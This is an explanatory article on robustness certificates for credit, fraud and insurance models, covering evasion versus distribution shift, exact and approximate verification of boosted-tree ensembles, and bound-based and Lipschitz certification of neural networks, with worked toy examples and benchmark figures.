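# Robustness certificates for machine-learning models in financial services

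## What a robustness certificate says about a credit or fraud model

A robustness certificate is a checkable guarantee that a machine-learning model has a stated property for every case in a stated set. For a lender, the property might be that an approval stands even if the applicant overstated her income by up to 10%. For a card issuer, it might be that a payment flagged as fraud stays flagged when the thief changes the amount or the hour. Some certificates are mathematical proofs that hold with certainty, while others rest on random samples and hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, where a change too small for the eye to notice could flip the label. Financial models differ from image classifiers in their data, their usual design, and the number of people with a reason to manipulate them.

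### The models and their data

Financial firms use learned models to score credit applicants, flag fraudulent payments and suspected money laundering, price insurance and generate trading signals. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed 352 firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the respondents, 57% had piloted or deployed AI for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and underwriting, and 52% for money-laundering controls and identity checks. Fewer had done so for trading and portfolio work (106 firms) or insurance underwriting (66). Participation was voluntary, and CCAF warns that firms already engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond.

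Most of these models take tables as input. Each row is one application, payment or policy, and the columns hold what the firm has on file, such as income, number of open accounts, merchant category and days since the last claim. Application forms, credit bureaus and payment messages supply data in this form, and market data usually reaches trading models as columns too, such as last week's return. Some columns hold numbers and others hold categories. Developers commonly replace a category column with several yes/no columns, one for each possible value, so that each row has exactly one "yes" among them. In *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit models, this expands the Lending Club loan data from 63 raw columns to 188.

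The columns also constrain one another. A loan's instalment follows from its amount, rate and term, and an applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. Changing every number slightly, which is harmless in a photograph, can therefore produce an impossible record.

The model behind the table is often a boosted-tree model. A decision tree is a sequence of threshold questions. *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2022) includes an example with only two questions, which can be read as a crude lending rule. The rule approves anyone who has been a customer for more than ten years. It approves other applicants only if they have made five or fewer recent credit applications, so someone with eight years as a customer and six recent applications is refused. In a boosted-tree model, each branch ends in a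 number instead of a decision. The model adds up the numbers from many trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Gradient boosting, the usual way of building credit and fraud models, made up 32% of all reported uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), while transformers, the design behind chatbots, made up 10%. That ranking may no longer hold across whole firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts generative AI at 56% of the systems that UK firms now report, although Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. A count of systems is also a poor guide to which model scores a payment, and Zeng and colleagues still describe boosted trees as a common production choice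 for fraud detection.

Neural networks are the main alternative. In a simple one, each unit multiplies the value in each column by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The network then converts a weighted sum of the units' outputs into a probability. Larger networks stack many layers of these units. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares networks pretrained on many tables.

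Whatever its design, the model usually outputs a score, which the firm turns into a decision using a threshold. For example, a lender might decline applicants whose predicted chance of default is 12% or more. The right threshold depends partly on how rare the bad cases are. In the four data sets that Zeng and colleagues use, the share of positive cases ranges from 20% for loan defaults down to 0.17% for card fraud, which is fewer than 500 frauds in 284,807 payments. A model that approved every one of those payments would be right 99.83% of the time but catch no fraud, so accuracy is a misleading measure when positive cases are this rare.

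### Evasion, distribution shift and strategic response

A model that did well on past records can fail later for several reasons, and each calls for a different guarantee.

Evasion means altering the input to obtain a wrong decision. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a dishonest customer who realises that a credit model favours unmarried people and lies about her marital status. The lie changes her record but not her chance of repaying. Evaders can shape a transaction or misstate a fact on a form, but they cannot freely rewrite credit-bureau records or the bank's internal risk scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified neural networks, that the mathematics does not depend on bad intent. A guarantee against a false income figure also covers a typing error of the same size.

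Distribution shift can happen without anyone altering a record, so a certificate about altered records offers no protection against it. Suppose a lender trains its model while interest rates are low, and rates then double. Applicants with the same incomes and debts as before now default more often. The model's answers could remain stable while losses mount. Few banks seem well placed to notice quickly. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 299 used AI in credit and risk decisions but only 19% had real-time monitoring for model drift. SAS, one of the survey's sponsors, sells risk software to banks, so the figure deserves some caution.

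A strategic response is a change that people make to their own data because they know or guess how the model decides. For example, an applicant who learns that card balances count against her may pay hers down before she applies. Her new balance is accurate, and she may have become a better risk because she has less debt to service. To the lender, however, this looks like evasion, because she used what she knew about the model to improve her score. Another applicant might borrow from a relative to clear the card for a month. That balance would also be accurate, but the applicant's risk would be the same as before.

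A lender wants its decision to stay the same when an applicant lies, but it should want the decision to change when her finances really improve. A certificate that rules out change in the second case would guarantee that she cannot qualify for a loan by improving her finances. Standard robustness experiments rarely separate these cases. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, lists among its limitations that its attacks do not fully encode borrowers' incentives, the feasibility of the changes or the checks that institutions carry out.

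### The parts of a certificate

A usable certificate specifies the exact model it applies to, the cases it covers, the property that holds across those cases, and the level of confidence in that claim.

The certified model includes the decision threshold and the steps that turn a raw record into columns. If the lender lowers its threshold from 12% to 10%, some certified approvals become refusals. A retrained model needs a new certificate, and 36% of the banks in IT-Online's report continuously retrain or update their models.

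Financial certificates differ most from image certificates in the set of cases they cover. For a photograph, the set usually contains every picture within some small distance of the original. Calzavara and colleagues consider such distances inappropriate for loan decisions because they do not capture what a change means. For example, a change from "married" to "single" has no obvious equivalent in pounds of income. They instead describe the attacker by rules and a budget. In certificates for distribution shift, the set contains whole populations.

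The most studied property is stability of the decision, but a certificate can also guarantee that more missed payments never raise a credit score. Some certificates are one-sided. For example, a card issuer may only need a guarantee that fraudulent payments can't be altered to pass as legitimate, since fraudsters have no reason to alter a payment so that it gets blocked. A proof about a fixed model gives certainty, while sampling methods leave a stated chance of error. These methods include conformal prediction, which attaches a range of likely answers to each output.

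For a single record, the basic stability property is local robustness. Write x for the record, f(x) for the model's decision on it, and d(x, x′) for the distance between x and an altered record x′. The model is robust at x, up to a distance ε, if

∀x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⟹ f(x′) = f(x)

A robustness certificate for a record x guarantees that the model f makes the same decision on x as on every record x′ within distance ε of x. Where distance makes little sense, a list of permitted alterations can replace it. The certificate then guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set A(x), which contains the records those alterations can produce.

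The two-question lending rule declines an applicant with six recent applications and eight years as a customer. Let A(x) contain every record in which her time as a customer is wrong by up to two years and everything else is unchanged. These records all show between six and ten years, so they follow the same branch to the same refusal. This argument is a complete certificate. It fails if the set allows errors of up to three years, because the rule approves the record with eleven years, which is a counterexample.

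### What a verifier can establish

A model with hundreds of trees is too large to check by hand, so a program called a verifier checks it. The verifier takes the model, the record and the perturbation set, then proves the property, returns a counterexample, or stops without reaching either result.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and only a sound verifier can issue a certificate. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the true set of altered records with a larger one that is easier to analyse. Suppose a verifier keeps a separate range for each column, such as 8 to 12 open accounts and 10 to 14 accounts in total. Those ranges admit an impossible customer with 12 open accounts out of 10. If the decision flips only for impossible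 customers, the verifier will fail to certify a decision that no valid record in the set could overturn. This does not produce a false certificate, but a verifier that fails to certify decisions for most applicants is not much use to a lender. However, Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means in practice that the running time of every known method can increase extremely fast as the network grows.

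The lending-rule certificate is local: it covers only inputs close to one applicant's, while a global certificate covers every possible input. No useful model can keep its decision stable around every input, because a model that approves some applicants and refuses others must change its decision somewhere, and applicants on either side of that boundary can have nearly identical inputs. Global certificates therefore cover other properties, such as a score that never rises with missed payments or a limit on how fast the score can change as the inputs change.

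Researchers summarise local certificates with certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as stable across the whole perturbation set. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 past applications correctly. If the verifier proves that 820 of those decisions are stable, finds a counterexample for 50 and reaches no result for 30, certified accuracy is 82%. The true share of correct and stable decisions is between 82% and 85%, depending on how many of the 30 unresolved decisions are stable. If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy can understate the true share but cannot overstate it.

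When one class is rare, certified accuracy can mislead even more than plain accuracy. A model that approves every payment catches no fraud, but because its answer never changes, it would score 99.83% certified accuracy on the card-fraud data against any alteration. A fraud team should ask for the certified accuracy on fraudulent payments alone.

### Why a passed test is weaker

A long run of failed attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than a proof, because testers can often try only a sample of the possible changes to a record. If an attacker can flip any of K yes/no fields, one record has 2^K versions. With 20 fields that is about a million, which a computer can check one by one. With 30 it is over a billion for each applicant, and numerical fields add many more. Suppose one altered version in ten million turns a refusal into an approval. A million random trials will miss every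 such version about nine times in ten, while a fraudster who searches deliberately needs to find only one.

Testers also search deliberately, but their result still depends on how good the search was. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands the known attacks, then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it. A sound certificate avoids this problem because it covers every alteration in the stated set, including those nobody thought to try. It gives no assurance outside that set. Tests are still useful because a single counterexample shows that a model isn't robust, and because some models that resist every attack tried can't practically be proved robust.

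### Stable is not correct

Every certificate of stability establishes only that a decision would not change, and the decision may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong about a case, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. When a fraud model scores a fraudulent payment as safe by a wide margin, for example, the certificate means that the thief can vary the payment within the set and still get it through.

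Suppose a credit model refuses an applicant whose credit bureau record includes a missed payment that never happened. If the corrected record lies inside the perturbation set, a certificate for that decision shows that the model would still have refused the applicant without the error, but not that the applicant would have defaulted.

Certifying that a model's decisions are correct would require knowing the right answer at the moment of decision, and Brau and colleagues judge that no current method comes close to doing this. It is harder in lending than in most fields, because a lender learns whether a borrower repays only months or years later, and never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Certified accuracy on a lender's repayment records therefore applies mainly to the people it chose to lend to.

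## Proofs about boosted-tree models

A boosted-tree model compares columns with thresholds and adds up the results, so its score changes in steps. If no tree has an income threshold between 40 and 44 thousand pounds, every income in that range produces the same score, other things being equal. The thresholds divide the space of possible records into boxes, and every record in a box gets the same score. The model can therefore produce only finitely many scores, and a verifier could in principle prove a property exactly by checking every box. In practice there are usually far too many boxes to check. A model with 23 columns and 50 thresholds on each has about 10³⁹, so verification methods have to rule out most of them without checking them individually.

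### Checking a single tree

A single tree is easy to verify. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. A record reaches a particular leaf, the endpoint of a branch, when its value in every column falls within that leaf's interval for the column. These intervals form the leaf's box. The verifier starts with the whole input space and cuts one interval in two at each question, so it finds every leaf's box in one pass through the tree.

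It then measures how far a record would have to move to enter each box. For column t, the required move εₜ is zero if the record's value already lies in the leaf's interval, and otherwise the gap to the nearest end. The smallest change that flips the decision is

r* = min (over leaves with the opposite decision) of max (over columns t) of εₜ

If r* is larger than the permitted change, the decision is stable.

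Under the lending rule from the previous section, the refused applicant has eight years as a customer and six recent applications. One approving leaf requires more than ten years, so she needs just over two more. The other requires five or fewer applications, so she needs one fewer. The verifier needs a common unit to compare years with applications, so Chen and colleagues rescale every column to run from 0 to 1. If the data covers 0 to 40 years and 0 to 10 applications, two years become 0.05 and one application becomes 0.1. The smallest change that flips the decision is then just over 0.05, in years as a customer. If the data covered different ranges, the smallest change could be in applications instead.

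### Adding up several trees

A boosted-tree model's decision depends on the sum of its trees' outputs, not on any single leaf. Suppose a lender approves an applicant when the outputs of three trees sum to a positive number, and knows only that her income is between £39,000 and £45,000. Tree 1 outputs −0.2 for incomes below £40,000 and +0.6 otherwise. Tree 2 outputs +0.4 across the whole range. Tree 3 outputs +0.1 for incomes below £44,000 and −0.4 otherwise.

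The quickest check adds each tree's minimum: −0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2. That is negative, so the check can't certify the approval. But tree 1 gives its minimum only below 40 thousand and tree 3 only from 44 thousand, and no income satisfies both conditions. The totals that can really occur are these:

| Income (thousands) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 to below 40 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
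| 40 to below 44 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| 44 to 45 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The true minimum is +0.3, which certifies the approval for the whole range. The crude check is sound, since it never reports a minimum above the true one, but it is incomplete because it combines leaves that no applicant can reach together.

Chen and colleagues treat this compatibility as a graph problem. They draw a point for every leaf that an altered record could reach, and a line between two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points with a line between every pair. The verifier searches for cliques containing one leaf from each tree. For an approval, the target is the clique with the smallest total.

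This works because boxes with sides parallel to the axes all share a common point if every pair of them overlaps. Three discs, by contrast, can overlap in pairs and still have no point in common. With boxes, the highest lower end in each column lies below the lowest upper end, so some record belongs to all of them. Each such clique therefore corresponds to a combination of leaves that a record can reach.

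Listing all the cliques of a large model takes too long, so Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups and apply the crude check to the groups. Merging trees 1 and 3 in the example leaves three compatible pairs, with totals of −0.1, +0.7 and +0.2. Adding tree 2's +0.4 to the smallest total gives +0.3, the exact answer. In a larger model, each round of merging tightens the bound but takes more time. The verifier can stop after any round, and the result is still sound.

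### Why the ensemble problem is NP-complete

A model with K trees of n leaves each has up to nᴷ combinations of leaves. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that finding a change to the input that flips the model's decision is NP-complete. Complete verification of a common type of neural network is also NP-complete.

Verifying a boosted-tree model is hard because the model can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that is a standard example of an NP-complete problem. The puzzle is to decide whether any set of yes/no values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is yes, or B is yes, or C is no". In the model, every column is a yes/no field that the attacker may set either way, and each condition has a small tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the approval threshold equals the number of conditions, a record is approved only when it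 satisfies them all. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly too. Checking a proposed solution is still easy, because it takes a single run of the model.

A model trained on loan records need not resemble a hard puzzle, and some questions about it are easy whatever its size. Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes at most on the order of

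min { nᴷ, (2Kn)ᵈ }

steps, where d is the number of columns. Columns that the perturbation set holds fixed drop out of the problem, so for a certificate about income alone d is 1, and the verifier can simply run the model once between each pair of neighbouring income thresholds. If three columns can change and each has 100 thresholds within its permitted range, there are 101³ boxes, about a million, and a computer can check them all. A lender worried about two or three self-reported fields may therefore not need a sophisticated verifier. The hard cases are perturbation sets in which dozens of columns move at once.

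### Solvers and anytime bounds

One way to handle the hard cases is to hand them to a general-purpose solver. Kantchelian and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold question becomes a variable that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and further constraints keep the answers consistent. In the three-tree example, let a stand for "income is below 40" and b for "income is below 44". The total is

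0.6 − 0.8a + 0.5b, with a ≤ b

The constraint encodes the fact that anyone below 40 is also below 44. Adding it raises the minimum from −0.2, which occurs at a = 1 and b = 0 (the impossible applicant from the crude check), to +0.3.

VeriGB, a tool that Einziger and colleagues published in 2019, instead encodes the trees as a formula for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. The formula states that a record lies in the perturbation set and that the model decides it differently from the original record. A solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists is a certificate. Both encodings can exclude some invalid records by adding linear conditions, such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts".

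An exact solver may run for hours and return nothing. Dropping the whole-number requirement doesn't help much. When Chen and colleagues tried it, the running time stayed in the same order of magnitude, while the guaranteed radius fell to roughly a tenth to a third of the true radius on most data sets.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a search that yields usable bounds from the start. It chooses one leaf from each tree, one tree at a time. For each partial choice, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the lowest value each remaining tree could contribute, counting only compatible leaves. It then continues from the most promising partial choice. In the example, taking tree 1's low leaf restricts income to below 40 thousand, so tree 3 can only give +0.1 and the total can't fall below +0.3. Taking tree 1's other leaf gives a bound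 of +0.6. After one step, these bounds prove that no income in the range leads to a refusal.

Veritas also produces complete records during its search, which give a lower bound on the model's highest output. If one of them flips the decision, it is a counterexample. Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on four data sets, including Allstate's records of 188,000 insurance claims, using models of 25 to 500 trees. For each data set they generated 2,160 random questions, with a limit of 30 seconds per question. Each question was to find the model's highest output under some restrictions on the columns. For the claims model, that output is the largest loss the model could predict for policies of a given kind. On three of the data sets, including Allstate's, the lower bound was at least half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. For the merging method of Chen and colleagues, the figure was between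 3% and 11%. A factor of two is still a wide margin for an insurer that wants to know its worst-case prediction, though it can be enough to show that a score stays on one side of a threshold.

### Running times on credit and fraud data

The early timing results come from fields outside finance. For a 300-tree model trained on physics data, Chen and colleagues found that the exact program took 68 minutes per record on average, while their merging method took 1.3 seconds and guaranteed a radius 79% as large as the true one. Such results made exact verification look impractical for large models.

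More recent results on credit data are better. In *CERBO*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) studied recourse, meaning a feasible and affordable change that would turn a refusal into an approval. They used an exact mixed-integer program to decide whether such a change existed for each of 35,009 rejected people. The models had 100 trees up to eight questions deep and were trained on FICO credit records, card-default records and two data sets from outside lending. The program reached the 20-second limit for only one person, and its typical running time ranged from 0.9 to 4.1 seconds across the certification experiments.

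That program can also test robustness. If it proves that no change within the budget leads to approval, the refusal is stable against all such changes. If it finds a change that does, the refusal is not stable. On ordinary models built with XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular boosting libraries, a faster search found changes that led to approval for 9% to 73% of rejected people, depending on the data and the budget.

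Hossain and colleagues regard such changes as desirable, and their training method creates more of them. On the FICO data with the smaller budget, it raised the share of rejected people with recourse from 9% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.9%. So by the same measure, at least 91% of refusals are unstable. A lender that wants applicants to be able to overturn a refusal through honest improvement but not through false statements would need a separate set of changes for each.

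Their own certifier takes only milliseconds, even for models with up to 1,000 trees. It narrows down a box of allowed changes tree by tree, then adds up the lowest score that each tree could give inside the box. A positive total proves that one particular change leads to approval but proves nothing about other changes, so the certifier can't show that a refusal is stable. It can also miss successful changes. On the models trained for recourse, the exact program found a successful change for 79% of the people checked, while the certifier found one for 57%.

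Verification time still rises steeply with model size. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured exact verification on data that included German credit applications and the IEEE-CIS record of online payment fraud. They used random forests, which average many trees instead of adding them up in sequence but pose the same verification problem. Running time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees, and using a tenth as many trees made verification 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. On the credit and fraud data, deeper forests were also easier to evade, because smaller changes were enough to flip their decisions. A weakness of the study is that it numbered the categories in each column and used those numbers to measure distance, so a change from category 2 to category 3 counted as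 smaller than a change from 2 to 9, whatever the categories meant.

Questions about the whole input space remain harder than questions about one applicant. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate how many of a model's boxes are sensitive. A box is sensitive if moving a chosen column across a threshold shifts the score by more than a set amount. Earlier verifiers could only report whether one such case existed. Their tool, XCount, estimates the number to within 10% of the true count with at least 90% confidence. On models of 10 to 100 trees, with 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, and the best general-purpose counting program solved 721.

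Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of its input space. But the count gives every box of the input space equal weight, whether it contains thousands of applicants or none, so a model could meet the limit even if most real applicants fall in sensitive boxes.

### Training models that are easier to verify

A firm can also train a model that is easier to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) proposes large-spread ensembles for this purpose. If an attacker can move each column by at most k in either direction, any two trees that use the same column must have thresholds on it that are more than 2k apart. Changing a column's value can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so the attacker can make the worst change for every tree at once. Adding each tree's minimum, the crude check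 from the example, therefore gives the exact answer, in time proportional to the size of the model.

The three-tree model fails this condition because its thresholds of 40 and 44 thousand are too close together. The income range of 39 to 45 thousand is 42 plus or minus 3, so the thresholds would have to be more than 6 thousand apart. If training had put tree 3's threshold at 47 thousand, that tree would give +0.1 throughout the range. The three minimums would then add up to −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = +0.3, which is the true minimum.

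This shortcut depends on separate limits for each column. If the limit instead applies to the total change across all columns, the problem is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. The attacker must choose which trees to target, based on how much change each requires and how far it moves the score. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with a table of the best result for each total amount of change, which is fast when the limit is a small whole number, such as three altered columns.

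These models are trained with a modified version of LightGBM, in which a threshold chosen for one tree rules out nearby thresholds in later trees. On a data set of spam web pages, verifying 500 records took 4 seconds, while an existing exact verifier took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary model of the same size. On one set of handwritten digits, the existing verifier was as fast or faster. Accuracy did not fall when the attacker had a separate limit for each column, and it fell by at most three percentage points against the other attackers.

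Large-spread models may lose more accuracy on a lender's data. Calzavara and colleagues tested only image and web-page data with 254 to 784 columns, which leaves plenty of room to spread thresholds out. If an attacker can set a column to any value, no gap between thresholds is wide enough, and their definition then allows each column to appear in only one tree. The FICO data has 23 columns, so a large-spread model for that attacker could have at most 23 trees. More trees can share a column if each column has its own limit on how far the attacker can move it. For example, about 50 trees can use the same column if its values run from 0 to 1 and can move by 0.01.

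Robust training instead aims to make more decisions stable, whether or not a verifier can prove it quickly. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates good cases from bad ones. Methods such as Groot also account for the records an attacker could push across the threshold, and score each possible split by the damage those moves could do. Other methods build each new tree in a boosted model to reduce the worst-case error of the trees so far.

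The effect of robust training on accuracy varies widely. For the physics model that Chen and colleagues verified, it tripled the average size of the smallest input change that flips a prediction but cut accuracy from 76.0% to 70.9%. For a small medical data set, it more than doubled that size and raised accuracy slightly, though the model classified only two more of the 154 patients correctly. Gerlach and colleagues found that the forests with the best balance of accuracy, robustness and training time, including Groot's, typically took the longest to verify. A firm that chooses a robust training method without checking verification time may end up with a model whose robustness takes too long to prove.

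### Attackers described by rules and a budget

Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 determines, more or less by accident, how changes in different columns compare. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese replace the distance with rewriting rules that make this comparison explicit. Each rule specifies a column, the values to which it applies, the change it allows and how much of the attacker's budget it uses. The attacker can apply the rules in any order, and more than once, until the budget runs out.

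Suppose someone who has been a customer for between five and nine years can claim up to one extra year at a cost of 1, because the bank rarely checks. Anyone with six or more recent applications can hide one at a cost of 4, because that means getting around the credit bureau. The refused applicant from the earlier example has eight years and six applications. With a budget of 3, she can claim a ninth year and then a tenth, but the rule for adding years no longer applies at ten, and the lending rule requires more than ten. Hiding an application would exceed her budget, so the refusal is stable. With a budget of 4, she can hide one application, which leaves five, and the lender approves her.

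To check this automatically, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese translate the tree and the attacker's rules into a short computer program. They then run the program on whole ranges of values at once, a technique called abstract interpretation. At each question, the verifier follows every branch that some value in the range could take. If all the branches it reaches end in the same decision, it certifies that decision. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because the ranges may include combinations of values that no sequence of rules produces.

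Hossain and colleagues prove that no set of separate column limits can reproduce a shared budget when two or more columns can change. Suppose an applicant can overstate her income and understate her debts by up to £4,000 in total. Separate limits of £4,000 would let her misstate both by £4,000, while separate limits of £2,000 would prevent her from misstating either one by the full £4,000.

The measure of how hard each change is to make can be wrong, and any certificate based on it may then be wrong too. Hossain and colleagues measure this difficulty by how far a change moves a person through the population, so going from the 40th to the 50th percentile of income counts as 0.1. An earlier method smoothed these percentiles. On a census data set where most people report no capital gains, it rated a rise from 0 to 1 at only 0.0003, even though that rise moves a person past everyone who reports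 none. Hossain and colleagues left the resulting near-perfect score out of their comparison. Overestimating the difficulty would be more dangerous for a lender, because a verifier would certify refusals that an applicant could overturn with an easy lie.

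## Proofs about neural networks, and how far they scale

A neural network's score changes continuously, so a verifier can't divide the inputs into boxes with one score each, as it can for a boosted-tree model, whose score changes in steps. Most verifiers handle networks whose units use ReLU, the operation that replaces a negative total with zero. Each unit is then either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its total. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the score is a weighted sum of the columns plus a constant, and its lowest value over a range of inputs is easy to calculate. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so even 100 units can have too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore begin with bounds that cover all the patterns at once.

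### Bounds for a network with two units

Suppose a lender approves an applicant when her score is positive, and only her income can change. Let x be the change from the income on her form, in thousands of pounds. The lender wants a certificate for errors of up to £2,000 either way, so x runs from −2 to 2. The network has two units, a and b:

a = max(0, x + 1), b = max(0, x), score = 0.3 + a − b

With no error, x is 0 and the score is 1.3, an approval.

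Interval bound propagation carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so a lies between 0 and 3, and b lies between 0 and 2. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.3 + 0 − 2 = −1.7, so the method can't certify the approval. It is fast but, like the crude check on trees, it can combine values that can't occur together. In this case, a is 0 only if income falls by at least £1,000, while b reaches 2 only if income rises by £2,000.

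Linear relaxation is tighter because it keeps track of how each unit depends on x. It replaces each unit with straight lines that lie above or below its true output. The second unit lowers the score, so the verifier needs a line above it, and the line through its two end points works: b ≤ 0.5x + 1. For the first unit it needs a line below, and a ≥ k(x + 1) holds for any slope k between 0 and 1. Together these give

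score ≥ 0.3 + k(x + 1) − (0.5x + 1)

With k = 1, the lowest value is −0.7. With k = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.2 for every income in the range. They cancel because a higher income raises both units. Interval bounds discard that information. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN search for the best slopes automatically.

### How splitting settles the question

Even the best of these bounds, −0.2, is inconclusive. Branch and bound resolves such cases by dividing the problem and bounding each part. The natural split here is at x = 0, where the second unit switches on. Below 0, b is 0, so the score is 0.3 + a, which is at least 0.3. Above 0, both units are on, and the score is 0.3 + (x + 1) − x = 1.3. The score is positive in both parts, which proves that the approval is stable.

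The same procedure can find a counterexample. If the constant in the score were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the lower part would have a minimum of −0.1. Running the network on a record with £2,000 less income would give exactly that score, which is a refusal.

For ReLU networks, splitting on units makes the method complete, because the bounds become exact once every unit is fixed as on or off. But each split can double the number of cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most of them early.

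Narrowing the perturbation set makes the proof easier because fewer units can switch on or off. If the income error is at most £500, the first unit is always on, with an output between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval bounds alone then give a lowest score of 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the verifier can complete the proof without splitting.

### Certified training

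Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on unaltered records. Certified training also penalises the worst result that the bounds allow when those records change. For the applicant above, ordinary training would use her score of 1.3, while certified training would also adjust the weights to raise the bound of −1.7. Developers usually use interval bounds for this because they are quick to recompute at every training step. Using them alone tends to reduce accuracy a lot, so newer methods such as MTL-IBP combine them with the errors on altered inputs found by an attack.

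*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Four of them use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each network, the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. A change of 2/255 means every colour value can move by up to two of its 255 steps.

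| Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

For the first network, the true share of correct and stable decisions lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on the true answers for the cases that timed out. For the wide network with the same permitted change, it lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, and those queries used nearly 35 days of computing time.

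Verification timed out less often on the networks trained for the larger change, probably because training against larger changes produces a network that is easier to bound. That training also lowered standard accuracy by more than 26 points. A lender would have to weigh such a loss against the value of the proof, and can't infer from image results how large the loss would be on loan data.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

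Another way to make certification cheap is to limit how fast the score can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. If a lender approves whenever the score F(x) is positive, the decision can't flip until the score has moved all the way to zero. Every change smaller than

r = |F(x)| / L

is therefore safe. One ordinary run of the network gives F(x), so the certificate needs no separate verifier. The constant itself is a global property.

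The hard part is finding a small L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one that is larger than necessary. In the two-unit network, each layer can stretch a distance by up to √2, so L is at most 2. The applicant's score of 1.3 then gives a radius of 0.65, or £650. But no income error would flip that decision, because the score never falls below 0.3.

Researchers therefore design networks in which no layer can stretch distances, so L is at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A penalty during training can pull each layer's weights towards an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. In practice, the weights only come close to orthogonal. A formula can also convert any set of trainable numbers into weights that meet the limit, for example by dividing them by the largest factor by which they stretch any input.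 Finally, the training algorithm can start with orthogonal matrices and take only steps that keep them orthogonal.

Training must also produce large scores on the correct side of the threshold, because a tiny score gives a tiny radius even when L is small. More data helps, and in one CIFAR-10 experiment that Brau and colleagues cite, doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Image researchers can generate millions of extra pictures, but a lender has no comparable supply of loans with known outcomes.

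In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They kept the weights orthogonal throughout training and replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of the image. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy rose by up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. The training uses low-precision arithmetic, so the guarantee also depends on rounding errors staying small.

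The radius in these results is a straight-line distance over all inputs together, which suits tables poorly. For a credit model with 23 numerical columns, a certificate of radius r covers a change of up to r in one column alone, but only about 0.21r in each column if all 23 change equally. Categories are a bigger problem. When each category has its own yes/no column, changing "married" to "single" switches one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is a distance of √2, or about 1.41. A certificate of radius 1 would not cover a single change of category unless the lender rescaled those columns.

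### The 2026 verification competition

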